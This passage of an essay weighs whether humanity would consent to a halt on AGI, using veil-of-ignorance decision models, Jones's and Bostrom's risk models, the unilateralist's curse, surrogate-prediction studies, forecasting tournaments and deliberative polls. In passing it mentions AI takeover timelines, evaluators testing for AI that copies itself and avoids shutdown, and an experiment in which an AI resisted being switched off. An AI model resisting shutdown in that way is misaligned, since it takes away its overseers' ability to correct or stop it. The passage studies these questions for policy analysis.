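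Computation might still help people negotiate, for example by finding a licensing scheme that both the nurse and the patient would accept, but Levine and colleagues do not think it can always replace negotiation. They write that actual bargaining between people becomes particularly important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, and a halt on AGI is plainly such a situation.

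## What formal models say rational people would choose

Philosophers and economists have built models in which rational choosers care about only a few things, such as how long they live or how much they consume. These models are much simpler than a simulated negotiation between eight billion people, and they can't show what real people would agree to. But their assumptions are explicit, so we can see which ones lead the choosers to accept a halt.

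### Two rules for choosing behind a veil

John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or ambitions. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea a few years earlier. But the two men gave their choosers different decision rules, so the choosers reached different agreements.

Rawls's choosers use maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, instead has each chooser assume an equal chance of being anyone in society and maximize expected utility. She works out how well off she would be in each position, takes the average, and picks the society with the highest average, even if some people do badly in it.

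To show what is wrong with maximin, Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who has to choose between a tedious job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so he would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he must take the tedious job, however unlikely a crash is. For the same reason, he could never cross a street. Harsanyi thinks people who use maximin in effect treat the worst outcome as almost certain.

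Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it made sense when three conditions hold: you have little or no basis for estimating probabilities; the safe option guarantees something you can live with, and you care little about getting more; and every other option might have an intolerable outcome. He later said the first condition matters least. He also stressed that his choosers are picking the basic rules of their society and will never get a second chance.

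The choice about AGI meets some of these conditions. Estimates of the risk are shaky, and nobody can choose again after extinction. But a halt does not guarantee an outcome everyone would find tolerable, because some people will die without a cure, and a chooser behind the veil can't rule out being one of them. A defender of maximin might reply that people have always tolerated living in societies where others die of disease, whereas nobody could call extinction tolerable. That reply has some force, though it would probably not persuade someone who is dying of a disease.

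Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality, not about the mathematics of decisions. Rawls's model represents people as autonomous and as owing one another reciprocity, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. If Moehler is right, imagining people as more rational won't tell us which decision rule they would use. Someone who says rational people would accept a halt to guard against the worst outcome has already made a moral choice on their behalf.

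### Years of life with and without AGI

A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose a person has L₀ years left to live without AGI. With AGI, she has L₁ years if it goes well, but with probability p it kills everyone at once and she has none. On average she can expect (1 − p) × L₁ years with AGI, so if she wants as many expected years as possible, she accepts AGI when

p < 1 − L₀/L₁

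Suppose L₁ is 60. Someone with 40 years left accepts AGI if the risk is below one third, and someone with 5 years left accepts it if the risk is below eleven twelfths. If they both think the risk is 50%, each can expect 30 years with AGI. The first therefore wants a halt and the second wants AGI, even though they agree about all the facts.

Two people who each have 40 years left can also disagree if one thinks the risk is 1% and the other thinks it is 50%. The table shows all three choosers and what each would do under maximin.

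| Years left without AGI | Believed risk | Expected years with AGI | Choice by expected years | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 59.4 | AGI | Halt |
| 40 | 50% | 30 | Halt | Halt |
| 5 | 50% | 30 | AGI | Halt |

Under maximin, everyone chooses a halt, because the worst outcome with AGI is immediate death and any number of years is better than none. The agreement is unanimous only because maximin ignores how likely extinction is and how much each person has to gain from AGI, so everyone would still choose a halt if the risk were one in a billion.

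Harsanyi's veil can also produce a single answer if everyone agrees about the risk. In a town of 100 people where 60 have 40 years left and 40 have 5, the average is 26 years. If the risk is 50%, the average with AGI would be 30 years, and a chooser who might be anyone in the town would accept it. But in an ordinary vote, the 60 people with 40 years left would choose a halt. If 90 people had 40 years left and only 10 had 5, the average without AGI would be 36.5 years, and Harsanyi's chooser would also choose a halt.

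Guarding against the worst outcome is also different from giving priority to the worst-off person. In the town, the worst-off people under a halt have 5 years left, and AGI raises their expected years to 30. Someone who shares Rawls's concern for the least advantaged might therefore prefer AGI, if they look at people's prospects instead of the worst thing that could happen. Harsanyi objects to giving the worst-off priority. He thinks a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two pneumonia patients should give it to the one who will fully recover, not to the one whom cancer will kill in a few months anyway. But his objection has less force here, because the people with the least time left gain the most from AGI.

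Harsanyi argues that people can't avoid putting a number on the risk, even if they would rather not. Suppose you can have $100 if a candidate wins an election, or $100 if she loses. Whichever you pick, you are acting as if that result is at least as likely as the other. Similarly, someone who has 40 years left, cares only about expected years of life, and supports a halt is acting as if the risk is at least one third.

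Besides their own expected years of life, most people care about their children, how good life is and perhaps people not yet born. They also don't value every year equally, and few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, so that the first years count for more than later ones, the limit falls from 33% to 18% for someone with 40 years left and from 92% to 71% for someone with 5.

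The example also gives everyone the same 60 years if AGI goes well, and it treats the halt as permanent, perfectly enforced and safe. A real halt might lead to a war, or to a safer AGI later. Two other, more elaborate models include some of what the example leaves out.

### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth. He imagines a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, which is equivalent to using Harsanyi's average when the population is fixed.

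In Jones's first model, each year of running an advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer permanently, but carries a 1% chance of killing them all. Jones estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year ($250,000 compared with $40,000). A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since the gain is 10%, the planner runs the AI. If the risk is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12%, and the planner shuts the AI down immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

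Even if the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the planner eventually stops running the AI, because as people get richer they value staying alive more and extra consumption less. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and exposes them to a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk.

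Jones points out that rich and poor people should feel very differently about this gamble. On his formula with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half times her yearly consumption. For her, a 2% risk is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so she would accept it for 10% growth, while the average American would refuse. Like the two people who had 40 and 5 years left, these two can agree about the risk and still choose differently.

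In his second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI, and then grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
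| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If the risk is 10% and the coefficient is 2 or 3, the planner rejects an AI that only makes people richer but accepts one that also makes them live much longer. Even infinite wealth would not make the first AI acceptable. With a coefficient of 2, the benefit a person can get from consumption is limited, and the planner would accept only a 7% risk to reach that limit. So predicting whether people with these preferences would agree to a halt requires knowing what AI will do for medicine as well as how dangerous it is.

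A planner who cares more about the future is more cautious if AI brings only wealth, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, every later generation lives longer, and in one version of the model a planner who hardly discounts the future accepts a risk of over 90%.

Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. His planner also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think the two are not equivalent, and that counting extinction as worse could lead to lower limits. Someone who cares about humanity's survival as well as the lives of its members would probably want the lower limits.

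### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. Similarly, without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

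Bostrom's first model has the same form as the example with 40 and 60 years, but assumes that a successful superintelligence would give people about 1,400 years, the average if everybody always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone with 40 years left should then accept any risk below 97%. Bostrom also gives the limit for a gain of only 20 years, which is a risk of one third. Whether a person should accept almost any risk or refuse one of 50% therefore depends almost entirely on whether we assume AI can stop people ageing.

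Jones's limits are lower partly because the AI in his model only doubles life expectancy. Under Bostrom's formula, doubling people's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones also gives less weight to later years.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year of waiting it falls by five percentage points, while an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying from something else, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years the risk is down to 19%. Another year would reduce it by less than two points, while the chance of dying from something else is still about 2.5%, so launching is now better than waiting. The table gives the best delay in some other cases.

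| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

So even people who care only about their own survival might accept a halt of about ten years, but only if the risk is high and safety research makes steady progress. They would seldom accept one that lasts for decades.

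These results depend on how people value the years they gain. Suppose the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it. In Bostrom's model, launching at once is best if all years count equally, but never launching is best if people give each year 3% less weight than the one before. If that discount still applies but life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. All three ways of valuing those years are rational, so specifying the level of risk exactly doesn't settle what a rational person would choose.

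Bostrom thinks a short pause would be most useful once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause for months or a few years at the end. But this requires that researchers can safely study a finished AGI and that whoever has it is far enough ahead to wait. Bostrom says the leading developer is currently at most a few months ahead. If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about how fast others will catch up, pausing that late would take as much power to stop everyone else as halting now.

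Like Jones, Bostrom finds that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable. If we apply his formula to a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is nine years for someone with forty years left to live and zero for someone with five. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch.

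He doesn't claim that people's opinions follow their interests, since people also have different beliefs about the risk and care about their families. For example, his critic Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and finds the case for speeding up abhorrent.

How much risk is rational also depends on whose deaths are counted. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the reason to hurry is that something else might wipe out humanity first, not that individuals are dying of old age. It can then be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and selfish actors who want to survive should accept more. A government might therefore get a different answer if it asked people to think about their own lives rather than the species.

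A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it as a reason to speed up anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible moral view, but its implications are still worth knowing. This seems fair, and Bostrom draws no policy conclusion from his models. Nobody can just set the date of superintelligence. He warns that a pause could drive research underground, become permanent by accident, or require a system of control that drifts towards totalitarianism. A rational chooser who believed these warnings might reject a forcible halt even if waiting looked better in the models.

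### Shared evidence and different starting points

In all these models, people with the same interests can still disagree because they have different beliefs about the risk. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior (how likely they think something is before they see the evidence), and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem seems to show that informed and rational people wouldn't disagree about the risk.

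For example, suppose two doctors with the same prior have each seen a different test result for one patient. One thinks there is a 70% chance that he is seriously ill, and the other thinks it is 20%. When they exchange these figures, each learns something about the other's result and changes her own figure. They announce the new figures and adjust again. Eventually they agree, even if neither reveals her test result.

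To argue from the theorem that idealized people would come to agree about AGI, a defender of a halt must assume that these people are perfectly rational, that they update their beliefs by the rules of probability, that each can trust the others to do the same, and that they share a common prior. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, note that the assumption of a common prior is especially doubtful in practice.

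People who start with different probabilities can share all their evidence and still be far apart. Suppose Mei starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that AGI would kill everyone, and Tom thinks it is 50%. They both learn of an experiment in which an AI system resisted being switched off, and agree that the result is four times as likely if AGI would kill everyone as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies the odds by four. Mei's odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which is about 4%. Tom's rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is 80%. If both would live 40 more years without AGI and 60 with a safe AGI, Mei still wants AGI and Tom still wants a halt.

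With enough evidence their views would converge, but to reach the limit of one third, Mei would need evidence about 50 times more likely to appear if AGI is deadly than if it is not. The most decisive evidence might not arrive until somebody builds AGI. Mei and Tom might also disagree about what the experiment shows. If Mei thinks it proves that researchers are good at catching dangerous behaviour, the result could make her less worried and Tom more worried.

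Some economists think rational people must have the same prior, because any difference in their beliefs should come from a difference in what they have learned. They call this the Harsanyi doctrine. If it is true, perfectly rational people who knew each other's beliefs would agree about the risk. But we would still need to know the correct prior for AGI, and current expert estimates suggest people who have studied the question don't know it.

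We could try to settle the disagreement by averaging. Suppose half of humanity thinks the risk is 10% and the other half thinks it is 60%. The ordinary average is 35%, which is slightly too high for a person with 40 years left to accept AGI. Another common method is to multiply the two odds together and take the square root, which gives a risk of 29%, low enough for her to accept it. Neither method is obviously right. If no method is, it may be indeterminate whether people would agree to a halt, even if we know exactly what everyone believes.

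Agreement about the risk would not be enough either. If Aumann's theorem applied perfectly, the person with 40 years left to live and the person with 5 would agree on the risk. But if they agreed it was 50%, one would still want a halt and the other would not.

### Ten actors guessing what humanity would agree to

An actor who could stop AGI might decide that, despite all this, humanity would agree to a halt. When several such actors can each act alone, even careful and well-meaning ones face what Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

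Suppose humanity would not in fact agree to a halt, and N actors are able to impose one. Each judges independently, and has a probability q of wrongly concluding that humanity would agree. The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That one actor can impose the halt even if the other nine judge correctly and hold back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed huge areas of farmland.

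The 65% figure assumes that the actors make mistakes independently. If they have all read the same books and talked to the same people, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one is wrong is closer to 10%. But the actors who can impose a halt are also likely to be those who were most confident from the start that humanity would agree to it, since an actor who expected humanity to refuse would have had little reason to spend years acquiring the means to force it. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about unilateral projects in general.

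One remedy is for an actor to consider what it would mean if only she wanted to go ahead with a halt. If nine equally capable actors have looked at the same question and held back, she is probably mistaken, and she should demand much stronger evidence than she would if she were the only actor. Another remedy is to hold a vote. If a halt needed at least six of the ten actors to conclude that humanity would agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistaken halt would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000.

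When a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor could go ahead only if she thinks a majority of those able to act would approve. They add that the imagined vote should perhaps include everyone affected, which would make it an appeal to hypothetical consent. The rule works only if actors can predict the vote. Bostrom and colleagues think it would help even when people overestimate how many others share their views, as long as the most enthusiastic realise that they are unusual. An actor who is sure that any informed person would agree with her has probably not realised this.

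The curse is as serious for companies building AGI as it is for a lone actor imposing a halt. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will release a dangerous system. Requiring unanimity creates the same problem for treaties. If a treaty needs ten governments to sign, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly refusing, a good treaty will fail 65% of the time.

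*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view of people who act alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American war in Vietnam was going badly, although most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. But Ellsberg gave information to the public and left them to decide what to do with it. Somebody who publishes evidence that AGI is dangerous also leaves the decision to the public, unlike somebody who destroys the world's GPUs.

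A supporter of a forcible halt can answer that halting by mistake is less bad than continuing by mistake, because people can restart AGI development later, though some will have died waiting, while extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to tolerate a higher chance of halting by mistake, but it doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, just as the case for knocking poison out of somebody's hand doesn't.

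## Experiments and expert exchanges that test whether people converge

An actor who imposes a halt because other people would approve of it is making a prediction about them. Nobody has tested that prediction on all of humanity, but researchers have tested similar predictions on smaller groups. Some of the earliest tests involved groups of students and small sums of money.

### Groups that chose incomes behind a veil

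Rawls expected people behind his veil of ignorance to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing wealth, and to choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested both predictions.

In their experiments, groups of five students learned about four principles and then tried to agree on one. Each student knew that the experimenters would afterwards assign her to an income class at random and pay her accordingly, so she had to choose without knowing whether she would be rich or poor. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution of incomes at random.

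Three imaginary societies show how the principles differ. Incomes are in thousands of dollars, and the three classes are the same size.

| Society | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 60 | 32 |
| B | 12 | 27 | 48 | 29 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 26 | 20 |

The difference principle selects C, because its poorest people have the most. Maximizing the average, as Harsanyi recommended, selects A. The other two principles set a limit and then maximize the average within it. Requiring that everyone have at least $10,000 selects B, and capping the gap between richest and poorest at $20,000 selects C.

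Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's book *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports the choices of 81 groups, including some in Canada and Poland. Every group agreed on a principle for distributing income, as Rawls predicted, but only one chose his difference principle. Sixty-three chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, ten to maximize average income alone, and seven to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In similar later experiments on individuals, only 9% of Stefan Traub and colleagues' subjects (2005) and 14% of Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's (2010) behaved as the difference principle requires.

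The experiments suggest that people who don't know their own place can agree, and that they tend to reject both Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's in favour of a compromise. They don't show that people would gamble with extinction. Rawls could fairly reply that the students had little to lose, since he thought maximin was justified by the risk of an intolerable outcome, and going home with one dollar instead of three is tolerable.

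The AGI counterpart of the students' favourite principle is to accept the benefits as long as the risk stays below some limit. People might agree on that as easily as the students agreed on theirs. But the students also had to set their floor in dollars, and different groups chose different amounts. People who agree to limit the risk would likewise have to set the limit, and they would also have to decide whether AGI exceeds it. The students never had to decide whether a danger was real, and they had a good reason to settle, because a group that failed to agree left its pay to chance.

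### Relatives who predict what a patient would choose

The students chose for themselves, but an actor who stops AGI has to guess what others would choose. Medical researchers have tested how well people do this, because doctors often ask relatives what a patient who can't speak would have wanted. The researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still answer, ask which treatments she would accept, and separately ask a relative to predict her answers.

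In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed all the studies of this kind published in English. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, they found 16, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved a treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Relatives predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time, a figure cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. A coin toss would have been right half the time. Relatives the patient had chosen did no better than those the law assigned, and discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly help.

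Later reviews are less clear about whether talking helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* covers studies that used hypothetical illnesses affecting the patient's mind. Agreement between patients and relatives ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, relatives who had already discussed the patient's wishes were noticeably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, which is about older couples, cites evidence that these conversations mainly stop people from answering "I don't know", which would mean that they make relatives more willing to answer but not more accurate.

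Even 68% may overstate how well relatives know the patient, because nearly all patients answer some questions the same way. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers put four choices about stroke treatment to 200 pairs of patients and relatives. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, relatives were right 96% of the time. But only five patients would have refused the drug, and relatives identified just one of them. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time.

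This crude method of guessing what most patients want would also have beaten the relatives on two of the other choices. It would have been right 90.5% of the time about an operation to remove the clot, compared with 87% for relatives, and 78.5% of the time about joining a clinical trial, compared with 74%. The last choice, about a different kind of trial, divided people much more evenly, and the relatives' predictions were no better than chance.

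So a majority is easier to predict than an individual. On the three lopsided choices, most relatives gave the same answer as most patients, even though they were bad at spotting the exceptions. If a halt needs only majority support, and the majority is large, an actor might predict the majority's view correctly without knowing what any particular person thinks. If humanity is divided almost evenly, her prediction could easily be wrong. If she needs everybody's agreement, she has to spot any exceptions, and the relatives missed four of the five refusals.

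Some researchers would like computers to make these predictions. A patient preference predictor would estimate what a patient wants from what similar people say they want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed going further by training a language model on the patient's own writing, but they did not test how accurate it would be. Better statistics might well make more accurate predictions than the relatives, who did worse than a rule that ignored the patient altogether.

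*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a tool that predicts what a patient would choose, but a common view was that relatives should decide what to do with the prediction. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what she would have chosen. Many relatives seem to think this way. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of them gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. Somebody who says that humanity would agree to a halt may likewise mean, without noticing, that a halt would be good for humanity.

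Researchers also can check a relative's prediction only against what the patient says now about an illness she does not have, not against what she would want while ill. Asking people today how they would vote on a halt after a year of study would have the same weakness.

### Forecasters who argued about AI for weeks

Researchers can observe whether people who disagree about AGI converge when they argue with one another. Aumann's theorem implies that perfectly rational people with the same prior would end up agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice organised long exchanges between people who disagree.

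The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for their own accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups also disagreed sharply about AI, and neither persuaded the other much.

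One possible explanation was that many participants had never properly considered the arguments about AI. The institute therefore organised a smaller exchange in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, online and by video. The worried participants were all experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

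They discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but the sceptics' arguments had little to do with it for three of them, who cited the growing attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

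Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that their disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. They also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would on average have reduced the gap to about 21.5.

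The two sides differed more in their starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, and wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

The two groups agreed about some important things. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant intellectual tasks. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

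Two people who agree that AI will probably take over eventually can still disagree about stopping it now if they expect the takeover at different times. A ten-year halt that begins in 2026 looks urgent to someone who expects it by 2045, but to someone who expects it in 2450, the halt would delay medicines to prevent something four centuries away.

A supporter of a halt might answer that people don't need to agree about the size of the risk if they agree about what to do. She could cite one sceptic who said that even a 1% risk is high, and another who said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. But most of the sceptics' estimates were well below 1%, and neither of those two said that the right policy was a halt. The choice of policy also depends on AI's expected benefits. If we use each group's final median estimate as the risk in Charles Jones's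 second model, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, a planner who expects only faster growth would reject AI at the worried group's 20% and accept it at the sceptics' 0.12%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the planner would accept it at either figure.

The exchange is some of the best evidence about what happens when capable people with opposing views study the arguments for weeks. It suggests that many opponents of a halt would not change their minds if they understood the case for it, because the opponents who took part understood it and still disagreed. But twenty-two people can't represent humanity, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. The exchange therefore doesn't show that ordinary people would fail to agree if they were informed.

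The result isn't unusual for such exchanges. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars from various fields who had worked with their opponents said whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change and 24% none, while 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, though many thought they now understood the problem better.

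If argument doesn't settle whose estimate of extinction risk to use, the two sides' forecasting records don't yet settle it either. In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 forecasts with what later happened. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%, but it did. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on all four questions about AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole set of questions. People who had forecast well over the short term did not share any particular view about extinction.

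### What experts thought in 2026

Those exchanges took place when AI was much weaker. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It asked one question twice, nine months apart: how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

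In the spring of 2026, the two groups also gave similar dates for AGI. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing by 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters' figures were 80% and 2047. Observable progress seems to have brought the groups closer together than months of argument did, though they converged on what AI will be able to do, which is a separate question from how dangerous it is.

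In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, it is still only a capable assistant by then. The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

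| Progress in AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median estimate for 2100 is therefore five times higher in one scenario than in the other, though the experts' values and knowledge are the same in both. An actor who says that informed people would accept a halt needs to state how fast she assumes AI is advancing. These figures also don't measure the risk of extinction, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could leave the rest alive.

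The specialists agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster said 70%. The public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both saw an even chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An emergency that frightens everyone might create actual consent to a halt, so people who expect such an emergency have a reason to prepare a treaty and wait.

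*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%. Calling 5% "the experts' view" therefore leaves out many researchers who think the danger is several times greater. But at least half of the researchers would consider the mean too high.

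Named experts are even further apart. Nate Soares, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sums up his view of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton's higher estimate, above 50%, is more than 400 times the sceptics' final median in the 2023 exchange.

People with very different estimates can still agree to slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. A supporter of a halt can reasonably cite this as real agreement between competitors. But they agreed only to slow down, not to stop, and certainly not to let a single actor stop them.

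These percentages may also not all be the same kind of thing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, three sides that nobody has seen, and two that are known to have no star. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind and comes more from ignorance than from chance. If so, two experts who say 2% and 40% might have the same evidence, with one reporting the lowest probability consistent with it and the other the highest. They could then agree about the evidence but disagree about a halt because they differ on how people should act when they know so little.

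### Citizens who received a briefing

Experts are a tiny part of humanity, and many have careers or reputations at stake. Deliberative polls recruit a sample of the public instead. Organisers ask participants for their opinions, give them balanced information and time to question experts and talk in small groups, then ask again. A citizens' assembly is similar, but its members usually write recommendations together. These methods come closer than any others to observing what people would think if they were informed.

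Discussion has narrowed some differences about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that at a Meta-commissioned forum on chatbots, people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved towards each other. But a smaller gap between groups doesn't mean that everyone has moved closer together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how deliberation can change who agrees with whom in ways that the usual measures miss. For example, if two people on opposite sides of a question persuade each other and swap positions, the group is as divided as before, although both have changed their minds. Support voiced during the discussion strongly predicted how the group would move, especially when people gave good reasons for it, but new arguments did not have the same effect.

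If that holds for AI, an assembly's result depends partly on who takes part. An articulate nurse who fears extinction might move her group towards a halt, while an equally articulate patient might move another group away from one. To learn what humanity would decide after discussion, an actor would have to average over many such groups.

The deliberations held in 2025 were mostly about AI that already exists. In October, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups who did not deliberate. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In November, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and act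 on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to using them in medicine and finance if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise the November forum. Outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, which protected against bias on the questions it covered. But the companies wanted to know how to build and deploy agents, so participants discussed which safeguards an agent needs. The discussion left out whether anyone should build more powerful agents, which is the question that matters for a halt.

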